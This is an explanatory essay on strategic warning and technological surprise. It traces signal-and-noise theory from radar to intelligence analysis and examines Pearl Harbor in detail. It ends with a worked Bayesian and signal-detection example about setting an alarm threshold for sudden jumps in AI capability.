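# Signals and noise in strategic warning: technological surprise from Pearl Harbor to AI

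## Strategic warning, signals and noise

Strategic warning means telling people who can respond that a major threat or change is coming, early enough for them to act. Interest in the subject goes back to December 7, 1941, when Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The United States could read secret Japanese codes at the time but did not expect the attack. Historians, political scientists and intelligence officers have argued since then about why good information so often fails to prevent surprise. Most of the cases they study are military attacks, but a new technology can upset a government's plans just as thoroughly, and people now have the same worry about artificial intelligence.

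Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, found little agreement among American agencies on what warning is. Some treat it as a product, some as a message, and some as a habit of mind. The most common distinction is between strategic and tactical warning. Grabo, who had spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the Defense Department, described tactical warning in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) as notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacker can no longer recall its forces. That may help a commander, but it gives political leaders almost no time to make decisions. Strategic warning comes early enough for countermeasures. Authors differ on how early that is, and John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a history of warning organizations, put it at between six months and two years.

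### The warning chain

A warning has to go through several steps to be useful. Someone collects evidence. Analysts interpret it and communicate a judgment to a person with authority, who decides whether to believe it and what to do. Soldiers, agencies or companies then have to carry out the response while there is still time. Proctor reports that the CIA has compared this sequence to a "fragile chain of warning", since a break at any step is enough for failure. If each of five links holds 90% of the time, and the links fail independently, the whole chain holds only about 59% of the time.

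In practice, the links do not fail independently. Grabo thought faulty analysis was a more common cause of failure than poor collection, and pointed out that it often leads to poor collection, because analysts who think a threat is remote do not ask anyone to look for it. Investigators who only count missing reports in a post-mortem can therefore blame collection for a failure that began in analysis.

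Strategic warning can fail because evidence is missing, misinterpreted or not shared in time, and history has examples of each. During the Second World War, Germany had no good evidence that the British were reading messages enciphered on its Enigma machine. Britain kept the Bombe, the device that helped to break them, secret until the mid-1970s, according to the US National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026). In Vietnam in 1968, American analysts saw a Communist build-up but misjudged what it meant. They did not expect a major offensive during Tet, the lunar new year holiday, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The same paper traces part of the surprise of September 11, 2001 to legal and cultural barriers that kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement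 from sharing what they knew in time.

A warning must also convince the people who decide whether to act on it. As national security adviser, Henry Kissinger reputedly said, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States repeatedly warned its allies, but Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) attributes the French and German doubts partly to the memory of Iraq, where American intelligence had been badly wrong two decades earlier.

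Even if leaders believe a warning, they may not have enough time to act on it. Mobilizing a defense takes days or weeks, so a warning loses value while it is being passed up the hierarchy. A good warning also does not guarantee a good outcome. The Biden administration accepted its agencies' judgment about Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. Ikani counts that as a warning success, and would grade analysis, communication and political reception separately instead of judging the process as a whole.

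People often disagree about which step in the warning process failed. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, cites research arguing that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents pursuing other policies did not recognize it. By contrast, Grabo, who worked for the government's interagency warning committee from its creation in 1950, wrote that North Korea's attack in June of that year largely surprised the intelligence agencies. Some of the disagreement may arise because the Korean War involved two surprises, the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention that autumn. Policymakers also have an interest in the answer. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that emphasizing failed warning lets them deflect blame for their own inaction.

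### The basic terms

A signal is evidence that points to an event that later happens. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant to that event or points to a different one. An indicator is something observable that someone picks in advance because it should change if the event is approaching. A prior is the probability a person assigns to an event before weighing the latest evidence. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen.

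Suppose a householder worries that a pipe is leaking under the kitchen floor. A damp patch appears near the sink, and the room smells musty, as it does every November. If the pipe is leaking, the patch was a signal and the smell was noise, even though the smell was real. If the patch came from a mop bucket, it was noise too. The householder's prior depends on the age of the pipes, so the same patch is more worrying above sixty-year-old pipes than above new ones. A sensible indicator is whether the water meter moves overnight with every tap off. If the householder takes up the floor and finds a dry pipe, that is a false alarm.

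Analysts can reliably tell signals from noise only in hindsight. Indicators are an attempt to get around this by deciding in advance what would count as a signal. American analysts began compiling lists of them in the late 1940s, particularly during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The lists covered what states tend to do before they go to war, such as mobilizing reserves, moving units forward and requisitioning transport. Proctor found that writers on the method largely agree that a good indicator is timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is hard to achieve because other activities can produce the same evidence. An army on exercise, for example, looks much like an army about to attack, and Russia used this similarity to disguise its preparations in 2022.

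Noise in intelligence takes several forms. In a crisis, the volume of reports can overwhelm analysts. Grabo described another hazard, false confirmation, in which several reports seem to support one another but all trace back to the same source. Opponents also create noise deliberately.

If a government acts on a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the warning looks false afterwards, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Some of the best warnings may therefore be recorded as false alarms. Writers disagree about how much harm actual false alarms do. Some think that leaders forgive them more readily than missed attacks, while others stress the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings.

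### Where the words came from

Signal and noise are engineering terms. In radar, the signal is the echo that returns when a radio pulse hits an aircraft or ship, and the noise is random electrical disturbance that the receiver also picks up. Engineers measure how hard the two are to tell apart by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. The mathematician Claude Shannon built a general theory of communication on such quantities in the late 1940s. Woodward applied it to radar in *Theory of Radar Information* and found that faint echoes carry very nearly as much information as an ideal communication system could at the same ratio.

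Early radar showed its returns on a circular display with a line sweeping around it, and an operator had to judge them. This wartime problem became the textbook example of signal detection theory in psychology, as in Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the theory in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021). One of them, John Swets, turned it into a general account of human decisions under uncertainty. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* describes this work as borrowing from the radar experts of the Second World War. The theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how readily that observer reports a signal.

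The terms "signal" and "noise" reached intelligence studies through the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that began in 1945 as an Army Air Forces project to retain wartime scientific talent. In the introduction to Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), Robert Zarate credits Roberta Wohlstetter, her husband Albert and their RAND colleagues with introducing the signal-to-noise ratio into thinking about intelligence. RAND's engineers and mathematicians made it a natural place for this to happen. Roberta Wohlstetter organized her book on Pearl Harbor around the two terms, with a chapter called "Signals for Honolulu" just before one called "Noise in Honolulu."

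The terms "signal" and "noise" fit intelligence less well than they fit radar. A radar engineer can measure the noise with no target present and repeat the test thousands of times, but an analyst sees each crisis only once. Noise in intelligence, unlike electrical noise, is also usually information about a different event, so it can support a conclusion that is reasonable but wrong.

### Technological surprise

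A technological surprise occurs when a technology's arrival, timing or use overturns a government's planning assumptions. Langan Riekhof and Lin call such a surprise strategic only if the development alters a whole domain and requires a major response. They concede that the second condition makes the label partly discretionary, because policymakers choose how to respond. The surprised party must also be a decision maker responsible for the matter, though specialists may have expected the development for years.

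Two classifications of technological surprise are in use. The older one, from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has four types, which the National Academies adopted from a 2009 symposium report. Langan Riekhof and Lin follow a technology through its whole life and identify six types. The two classifications overlap as follows.

| Source of surprise | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin | Defense Intelligence Agency example, from the National Academies |
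|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new science or technology | Prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA (1982) | American stealth aircraft |
| Exposure of a rival's secret advance | No separate category | British reading of Enigma |
| Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb (1949) | British radar in the Battle of Britain |
| Novel use | Hobby drones as weapons in Ukraine | Massed German tanks in France (1940) |
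| Fast or wide diffusion | Facebook's growth into a main source of news | None |
| Later effects | Asbestos and cancer | None |
| Compounding with other technologies | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones spread | None |

The categories overlap. Stealth aircraft are listed as a scientific breakthrough, but the program was highly classified and would fit just as well under secret advances. It also drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, so the basic science was hardly new to the Soviet Union, the country it surprised. The more revealing difference is in the bottom three rows. The Defense Intelligence Agency's types describe a rival gaining an edge, while Langan Riekhof and Lin expect the larger risk to come after a technology has arrived, when people use it in ways its makers never planned.

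### How a technology differs from an attack

Analysts of military threats usually divide a threat into capability and hostile intent, and intent is harder to assess. Grabo held that the political context decides the question of intent at every stage, and political preparations are far easier to hide than tanks. Spies also cannot discover an adversary's decision if it has not made one yet. With a technology, the emphasis moves to capability, meaning whether it will work, how well, and when. Secrecy can hide the answers, and sometimes the developers do not know them either.

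This lets a government draw warning from its own laboratories, which it cannot do with an attack. In the Second World War the Germans tested metal strips that would confuse radar, then dropped the project for fear that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The British had the same idea and used it against them. Michael Handel, whom the National Academies quote on the episode, concluded that it is more prudent to assume "that the enemy knows as much as oneself".

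Technologies also tend to develop over years. Almost seventy years passed between Edison's light bulb and electric light in most American homes. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that academic papers, patents and commercial activity provide ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which technologies will matter. Slow development leaves more time to respond, but there may be no moment when anyone feels obliged to sound an alarm. There may also be no enemy to watch. Nobody intended asbestos to cause cancer, so monitoring a hostile government's plans would not have helped.

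A trained observer can count tanks, but judging a claimed breakthrough may take one of the few people who work on the problem, and they may disagree. An intelligence agency may have nobody assigned to the subject. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that a breakthrough can be difficult to distinguish from an error when it is announced, and that hype adds noise. Prions contradicted the prevailing view of what an infection requires when they were discovered in 1982, yet they proved real, while cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could occur near room temperature, contradicted accepted physics and did not hold up.

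These are differences of degree. Most crises that end in war also have long-standing causes, and a government's decision to pay for an atomic bomb is an intention like any other. This overlap makes it reasonable to try applying a theory of surprise attack to technology, but not to assume that it will fit.

### The theory and its questions

Fear of a sudden nuclear strike drove much of the early work, and Cold War scholars coined the term "strategic surprise" for attacks of that kind, as *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* recounts. Four of these scholars matter most here. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that the true signs of the attack were lost among irrelevant and contradictory ones. The American political scientist Richard Betts, in *Surprise Attack*, argued that the problem came later, when political leaders disbelieved their intelligence services'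 warnings. Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, studied the paradoxes of surprise, such as how a move's riskiness can lead its victim to rule it out. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli scholar, examined how individuals' judgment and their organizations combine to produce surprise.

Their work leaves three questions to examine in the historical record: why people who hold the signals miss them, why leaders discount warnings that reach them, and whether better warning can prevent surprise or only make it rarer and less damaging.

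## Pearl Harbor, 1941

Aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The attack killed more than 2,400 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Within hours Japan also struck Malaya, Thailand and the Philippines. American leaders had expected war in Southeast Asia and had told their commanders so ten days earlier, but few of them expected it to reach Hawaii.

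Wohlstetter used the 39 volumes of hearings and exhibits that Congress published after the war to reconstruct what information officials in Washington and Honolulu had before the attack. She concluded that they had plenty. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, in a passage quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

### What Washington and Honolulu knew

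The best American source was Magic, the cover name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic codes. Tokyo and its embassies sent their most secret messages through a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple, which Army codebreakers had solved in September 1940. David Kahn wrote in *Why Weren't We Warned?* (1991) that the Americans could read most Purple messages within hours. Messages in one family of lesser codes, which consulates also used, took a week on average to reach readers. Washington could follow Japan's diplomacy closely but could hardly follow its fleet at all, because the navy's main operational code, JN-25, was much harder to break. By December 1941 the codebreakers understood only 10 to 15 percent of each JN-25 message.

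Admiral Kent Hewitt, who investigated the attack for the Navy in 1945, listed the translated Japanese messages by date in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*. On November 5, Washington learned that Tokyo had given its ambassadors until November 25 to reach an agreement with the United States. On November 22, it learned that Tokyo had extended the deadline to November 29, after which "things are automatically going to happen." A message translated on December 1 told the Japanese ambassador in Berlin to warn Hitler that war with Britain and America might break out very soon.

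American officials correctly read these messages as signs of war, but the messages did not reveal where it would start. Other reports seemed to show where. On December 2, the American naval commander in Asia reported 21 transports anchored in Camranh Bay, Indochina, and three submarines heading south (Joint Committee, *Despatches on Kra Peninsula Alert*, 1941). The report was good evidence of Japan's coming southern offensive but was noise for anyone trying to predict an attack on Hawaii.

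Washington also had Japanese requests for information about Pearl Harbor. In September Tokyo had asked its Honolulu consulate to divide the anchorage into small areas and report which ships lay in each. According to Kahn, American officers at the time took this as a sign of Japanese thoroughness or a way to shorten messages. After the attack it looked like a request for a target map. Tokyo was asking about other ports too. Kahn counted 59 intercepts about ship movements in the Philippines between August 1 and December 6, against 20 about Hawaii. In early November Tokyo also asked for the types and numbers of aircraft at Manila.

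Four more translated messages about ships at Honolulu became available between December 3 and 6. In one, Tokyo asked the consulate to report even when no ships had moved. This request suggests an interest in ships as stationary targets, but the translation reached officials only two days before the attack, when translators were producing 50 to 75 translations a day.

Neither Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, nor General Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, received any of these intercepts. Kimmel's radio intelligence unit could not read the Japanese navy's messages, so it relied on traffic analysis, inferring where ships were from who was transmitting, how often and to whom. On December 2 Kimmel learned that the unit had lost track of several Japanese carriers. Nobody had detected their radio signals for more than two weeks, according to the Department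 of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995).

The carriers had also gone silent in February and July 1941. Both times, American analysts guessed correctly that the ships were waiting near Japan, and they made the same guess in December. Admiral Richmond Turner, the Navy's chief war planner in Washington, testified that he took a sudden drop in Japanese radio traffic as proof that the fleet had sailed. Either interpretation was consistent with an attack to the south. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) attributes the fleet's undetected approach to deception, tight security and Japan's own radio intelligence.

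On November 27 Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, sent Kimmel a direct warning. His dispatch began, "This despatch is to be considered a war warning" (Chief of Naval Operations, *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Stark expected a Japanese move within days and listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, and possibly Borneo, but he did not mention Hawaii. Over the next ten days Washington also told Kimmel that the Japanese were destroying their codes. Governments do this before a break in relations or a war, but it did not show where Japan would attack.

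### Why the signals did not stand out

The evidence about other theaters deserved attention. On October 16 Stark told Kimmel that war between Japan and the Soviet Union was a strong possibility, and that Japan might also attack Britain and the United States. By late November the troop convoys made a southern offensive the best-supported hypothesis. An analyst who weighed every report fairly would still have had more reason to worry about Manila than about Oahu.

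Expectations then shaped how officials interpreted new evidence. Admiral Royal Ingersoll, Stark's deputy, testified that the Japanese had landing craft of a kind they could use only in the Far East, according to the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*. It was reasonable to infer from this where Japan might invade, but a carrier raid needs no landing craft. Stark testified that he and his advisers generally did not expect a raid on Hawaii. Turner said that he had expected some kind of attack there, but had left Hawaii out of the warning because he did not think Japan would try to land troops. However, he said this after the attack, and nothing in the warning he drafted suggests that he expected one on Hawaii.

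Some of the expectations were prejudices. A. R. Northridge, in an article released by the CIA, recalled a widespread American belief that the Japanese could copy weapons but not invent them, and that their eyesight was too poor for flying. Foreign military observers in China had seen evidence to the contrary. Northridge also described an American military estimate from about the time of the attack that covered the possibility of Japanese cruisers raiding merchant ships near Panama, but not of Japanese ships approaching Hawaii.

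The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this failure of imagination in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which the consulting firm SKMurphy (2018) reprints in part. He thought planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." A possibility they have not seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it unlikely and do not consider it. Schelling called this a "poverty of expectations" and thought it more dangerous than a lack of skill in reading signals.

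Secrecy made it harder to combine the evidence. If Japan learned that the Americans were reading its messages, it would change its codes, so only a handful of senior officials saw Magic. Officers carried the papers to them in locked briefcases, waited while they read, then took the papers back and burned them. The officials therefore could not keep the messages and compare them from week to week. As Wohlstetter describes it, the evidence was scattered among several agencies, and nobody at the center had put it together.

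Commanders in Hawaii also withheld information from one another. Kimmel did not tell Short about the missing carriers. Admiral Newton, who took the carrier *Lexington* and a strong escort out of Pearl Harbor just before the attack, testified that he had never seen the war warning.

Divided responsibility caused delays. The Army and Navy decoded diplomatic messages on alternate days and shared too few translators. Early on December 7 the Navy decrypted an instruction to the Japanese ambassador to deliver his government's final reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Honolulu. The Navy had no Japanese translator on duty that Sunday, so it sent the message to the Army and did not get the translation back until some time between 9:00 and 10:20 a.m.

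General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, then wrote a warning to his commanders. The Army's radio could not reach Hawaii, so the warning went by commercial cable, and Short's staff decoded it about four hours after the attack. Hewitt thought that a translator on duty might have saved several hours, but said it was speculative whether that would have changed anything.

Earlier alerts had also passed without an attack. In June 1940 the War Department had put the Army in Hawaii on full alert against a raid from across the Pacific. In the summer of 1941 Navy planners predicted a Japanese attack on Siberia in August. After the October 16 dispatch, Kimmel sent submarines and patrol planes to outlying islands and put some of his ships on 12 hours' notice. He received another message on November 24. The war warning was the third in six weeks, and one of his staff officers testified that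 it led to little further change in the fleet's deployment.

This may be the cry-wolf effect, but Kimmel could also reasonably have thought he was already doing what Washington wanted, because Stark had approved his October measures.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. In experiments, people told an outcome usually rate it as more likely than people who are not told. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared later students of the attack to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily spots the clues. She thought that in most accounts the confusion fades from memory first, which makes the signals look unnaturally clear.

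This helps to explain the persistent theory that President Franklin Roosevelt knew of the attack and let it happen. People who think the clues were obvious conclude that someone must have hidden them. Laurance Safford, who had run the Navy's codebreaking unit, claimed that on December 4 Japan had broadcast a prearranged phrase, "east wind rain," in a weather forecast, and that someone had removed the intercept from the files. Almost nobody else supported him. Kahn points out that the phrase would at most have confirmed that Japan's relations with the United States were in danger, which everyone already knew.

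Hindsight also makes lucky forecasts look more impressive than they were. Northridge describes an American professor who, on December 5, predicted a Japanese attack that weekend, including a diversionary raid on Hawaii. He used only newspapers and his own knowledge of East Asia. That same weekend, well-known experts at a conference called "Peace in the Pacific" agreed that the United States was unlikely to be drawn into fighting there. People remember the professor because he was right, but we cannot infer from his success how many other people made equally confident predictions about other places.

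### The shallow-water torpedo

The attack also contained a technological surprise, though American officers had been writing about the problem for months. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft dives deep before it levels off, and in shallow water it can hit the bottom. In the open sea, Japanese torpedoes plunged 150 feet, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum. Pearl Harbor was only 40 to 45 feet deep, which was a physical reason to think ships there were safe from torpedo planes.

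In November 1940 British carrier aircraft torpedoed three Italian battleships at anchor in Taranto harbor. Within two weeks Stark wrote to Kimmel's predecessor that the raid had made him even more worried about the fleet in Hawaii, which he considered by far the most profitable target there for a sudden attack. *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the record of the congressional investigation, reproduces the letter.

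The obvious defense against torpedoes was to hang heavy nets in the water around the ships. In a February 1941 letter to Kimmel, Stark wrote that planners could assume a torpedo plane needed at least 75 feet of water (Navy Department, 1941, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*). He thought the shallow harbor limited the need for nets. Nets were also expensive and slow to lay, their moorings took up about 200 yards, and the harbor was crowded with ships that might have to leave quickly. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, replied that the water was 45 feet deep and recommended against nets. Kimmel agreed to go without them until someone developed a lighter kind (Kimmel, 1941, *Exhibit No. 18 (Hart Inquiry)*).

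On June 13 Ingersoll withdrew the 75-foot rule. He wrote in the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941) that American and British torpedoes had made good runs after diving considerably less than 75 feet, so nobody could assume that any depth of water made an anchored ship safe. But he added that an attack was "much more likely" in water at least 10 fathoms (60 feet) deep. He addressed the letter to naval districts, including Hawaii's, and sent Kimmel a copy. The table converts the Navy's figures to feet.

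| Figure in the Navy's letters of 1941 | Feet |
|---|---|
| Depth that Stark thought desirable for dropping torpedoes, February | 150 |
| Minimum depth that Stark assumed, February | 75 |
| Depth of the British drops at Taranto, February | 84–90 |
| Depth of the British drops at Taranto, June | Mostly 78–90, a few perhaps 66–72 |
| Depth at which Ingersoll thought attack much more likely, June | 60 or more |
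| Depth of Pearl Harbor, from Bloch's reply in March | 45 |

Other sources give shallower figures for Taranto. The museum puts the water there at 60 to 75 feet, and Correll (2017) describes the two harbors as about equally deep. If Correll is right, the British attack on Taranto had already shown that an attack on Pearl Harbor was possible, but it had not if the Navy's figures are right, because they make Taranto deeper and therefore easier to attack.

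Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's fleet, was already considering an attack on Pearl Harbor before the British raid on Taranto. Correll thinks the raid confirmed the idea was feasible, and that serious planning and torpedo experiments followed. Japanese pilots practiced dropping torpedoes from very low altitude. Engineers added wooden fin pieces that reduced the torpedo's rolling, so that its rudders could bring it up sooner, and that broke off when it hit the water. The last of the modified torpedoes were ready only weeks before the attack. Forty of the attacking aircraft carried these torpedoes, which did much of the damage to the battleships.

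American officers had no report of Japan's modified torpedo, but they still had reason to reconsider the nets. They knew by June that American and British torpedoes could work in shallower water, and a cautious planner would have assumed that Japan's could too. But Ingersoll did not ask anyone to revisit the decision against nets. His letter removed one of the reasons for that decision but left the objections about space and cost in place. It also left the impression that an attacker would prefer a deeper harbor.

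### Too much noise or too few signals?

Kahn thinks Wohlstetter got the main point wrong. "There were no true signals, no clear indications of the attack," he wrote. Tokyo did not tell its ambassadors or consuls about the plan, and it never radioed the strike force a message that mentioned Pearl Harbor. On this view, the noise did little harm because Japan's messages contained almost nothing about the plan for codebreakers to find.

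Wohlstetter and Kahn disagree partly because they define "signal" differently. Wohlstetter counted any clue that pointed to the attack, so the request to divide up the harbor qualifies. Kahn counted only clues that clearly indicated an attack on Pearl Harbor. He applied the same standard to naval messages that the Americans intercepted in 1941 but decrypted only later. Fred Parker, a retired intelligence analyst, thought these messages pointed clearly to Hawaii. One was the order "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208," in which the digits stood for December 8, the date of the attack in Tokyo time. Kahn replied that even this order looks clear only in hindsight.

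Kahn is probably right that even a perfect analysis of the available evidence would not have produced a warning with a date and a target.

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, made a related argument by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. After Pearl Harbor, the Navy's codebreakers in Hawaii worked harder on JN-25. They still read only a small part of the traffic, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025), but by spring they could see that Japan was preparing an operation in the central Pacific. They identified its target, which the Japanese called "AF," as Midway. To check, the Americans had Midway report by unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese soon reported in their own messages that AF was short of water.

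Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over Kimmel's command, placed his carriers where they could ambush the Japanese fleet near Midway, and his pilots sank four carriers. Levite argued that the important difference from the navy's failure six months earlier was that it now had good evidence of the enemy's plans. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases, but added that leaders must also be willing to listen.

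Betts replied to Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). He saw a pattern of disbelieved warnings in most major surprise attacks. Pearl Harbor may be an exception, and if so, it is a poor basis for a general theory.

The comparison with Midway is also limited because the United States was already at war by June 1942. Nobody had to judge whether Japan would attack at all, and Nimitz did not have to worry about provoking it. In late November 1941, Washington had told its commanders that it wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. With only these two cases, we cannot separate the effect of better information from the effect of already being at war.

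The attack on the Philippines is evidence that intelligence collection was not the only problem. American forces there had a Purple machine, which Kimmel lacked. They also learned of the Pearl Harbor attack nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft arrived, but the raid still caught many of their planes on the ground.

If Kahn and Levite are right, governments should put more money and people into collecting intelligence. Kahn imagined American radio operators in the Tokyo embassy, a spy in Japan's high command or regular reconnaissance flights over Japan, and admitted that none of these would have been easy. In Wohlstetter and Betts's view, the effort should go into questioning assumptions and preparing responses, because another thousand intercepts might only have added to the translation backlog.

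How specific a warning must be depends partly on what it is for. Nimitz needed to know the place and approximate date of the attack to set an ambush at Midway. Short needed only to believe that an attack was possible to justify keeping ammunition beside the guns at Pearl Harbor.

### Acting on ambiguous warnings

Wohlstetter ended her book by arguing that "we have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it." No source of intelligence would provide certainty, so plans had to work without it. In her 1965 article she added that governments should prepare a more selective range of responses in advance, to match their actions to the ambiguity of their information and limit the harm from being wrong either way. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* later modeled this kind of choice mathematically.

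The Navy had no such range of responses in 1941. It had a detailed plan for war with Japan, but Captain Glover, a Navy war planner, told investigators that the plan was not suitable as a warning measure. Turner thought carrying out only part of it would have been too complicated. Stark instead told Kimmel to "execute an appropriate defensive deployment," a term Bloch could not remember having seen before. Kimmel did not ask what it meant. Turner expected Kimmel to send out scouts, put his carriers to sea and bring his ships to a high state of readiness. The Navy Department left the details to Kimmel and did not ask what he had done.

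Short received a similar warning from the Army and concentrated on preventing sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy targets for bombers. He assumed that Washington would warn him before an attack, so he kept his fighters on four hours' notice and the ammunition for his antiaircraft guns some distance away.

Hawaii had too few long-range patrol planes to search in every direction every day, and constant patrols would have worn out the aircraft and interrupted training. Short could have taken other precautions that were easy to carry out and reverse, such as moving ammunition to the guns and keeping some fighters ready to take off in minutes. Because war was expected somewhere in the Pacific within days, those steps would have been sensible even if no Japanese carrier had come near Hawaii.

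## Warning as a calculation of odds and costs

An easy precaution, such as moving ammunition to the guns in Hawaii, can be worth taking even if an attack is unlikely. Probability theory makes this argument exact by separating how likely an event is, given the evidence, from how strong the evidence must be before a warning is worthwhile.

Suppose a government office watches for capability jumps, meaning increases in what AI systems can do that are large and fast compared with the previous trend or with what decision makers expected. Each month the office must decide whether to warn that a jump is about to happen. The chance of a jump in any given month is 2 percent, and missing one does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

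### Updating the odds

A 2 percent chance is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To update the odds, the office needs the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if a jump is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no jump is coming. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, then takes one multiplication:

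odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a laboratory that usually publishes a lot goes quiet, and the office thinks this is three times as likely before a jump as in an ordinary month. The odds of a jump rise from 1:49 to 3:49, which raises the probability from 2 percent to 3/52, or about 6 percent. There is still about a 94 percent chance that no jump is coming.

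Even much stronger evidence can leave a rare event unlikely. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 employees for drugs when 2 percent of them are users. The test catches 95 percent of the users (19 of 20) and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else (49 of 980), so only 28 percent of the people who test positive use drugs. In experiments, people often overlook this effect of the base rate, which is how common the event is to begin with.

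### Reports that repeat one another

When the office has several independent pieces of evidence, it can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. If four weak signals arrive, each three times as likely when a jump is coming as when it is not, the probability of a jump rises from 2 percent to 6, 16, 36 and then 62 percent.

Now suppose that all four reports come from the same engineer, who spoke to a journalist, a diplomat, an investor and a rival company. Only the first report should change the odds. The other three would have arrived whether or not the engineer was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at about 6 percent instead of the 62 percent that four independent reports would justify. Grabo called this kind of repetition false confirmation.

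Real cases usually fall between full independence and full dependence. Four analysts may have separate sources but share an assumption about what a laboratory's silence means, so they tend to be wrong together. Analysts can test for this by asking how likely a second report would have been if the first were wrong. If it would have been just as likely as if the first were right, it adds nothing. This is hard to check because agencies often hide the identity of their sources even from other analysts.

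### Setting the alarm threshold

Bayes' rule gives the office a probability, and signal detection theory gives it a way to decide when to sound the alarm. Suppose the office combines all its evidence each month into a single score. The scores from quiet months form a bell curve centered on zero, and the scores from months before a jump form a second bell curve of the same width, centered on a higher number. The distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score is useless. In the example d′ is 1.5, so the centers are clearly separate but the curves still overlap a good deal.

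The office picks a threshold and warns whenever the score is above it. The hit rate is the share of jumps it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet months in which it warns anyway. Because the curves overlap, lowering the threshold raises both rates. Engineers plot the possible pairs of rates as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. McClelland stresses that no point on this curve represents better detection than another. The points differ only in how much the observer fears each kind of error, but a larger d′ moves the whole curve.

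The best threshold is the score at which warning and staying silent have the same expected cost. Write p for the chance of a jump before the office looks at the evidence. Silence is costly if a jump is coming, so its expected cost at a given score is proportional to p, times the height of the jump curve there, times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of an alarm is proportional to (1 − p), times the height of the quiet curve, times the cost of a false alarm. The ratio of the two heights is the likelihood ratio. Setting the costs equal gives:

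likelihood ratio at the threshold = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

An appendix by the National Academies derives an equivalent rule for choosing the cutoff of a medical test.

In the example, the formula gives 49 × 1/100, or 0.49. Because this ratio is below 1, the office should warn even when the evidence points slightly toward a quiet month. With a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a jump exceeds 1 in 101. The chance is already 2 percent before any evidence arrives, so the office should stay silent only if the evidence lowers it below 1 in 101.

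The table shows the result and how it changes with the costs and with d′.

| d′ | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Jumps caught | Quiet months with an alarm | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 49 | 3% | 0.04% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 4.9 | 38% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.49 | 89% | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.49 | 96% | 10% | 16% |

With a d′ of 1.5 and the original costs, the office catches 89 percent of jumps. It also sounds almost five alarms a year for an event that happens about once every four years, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are true. It is still doing its job well, because over 1,000 months its errors would cost as much as 604 false alarms, compared with 980 if it warned every month and 2,000 if it never warned. Anyone who judged the office by the share of its alarms that came true would probably close it.

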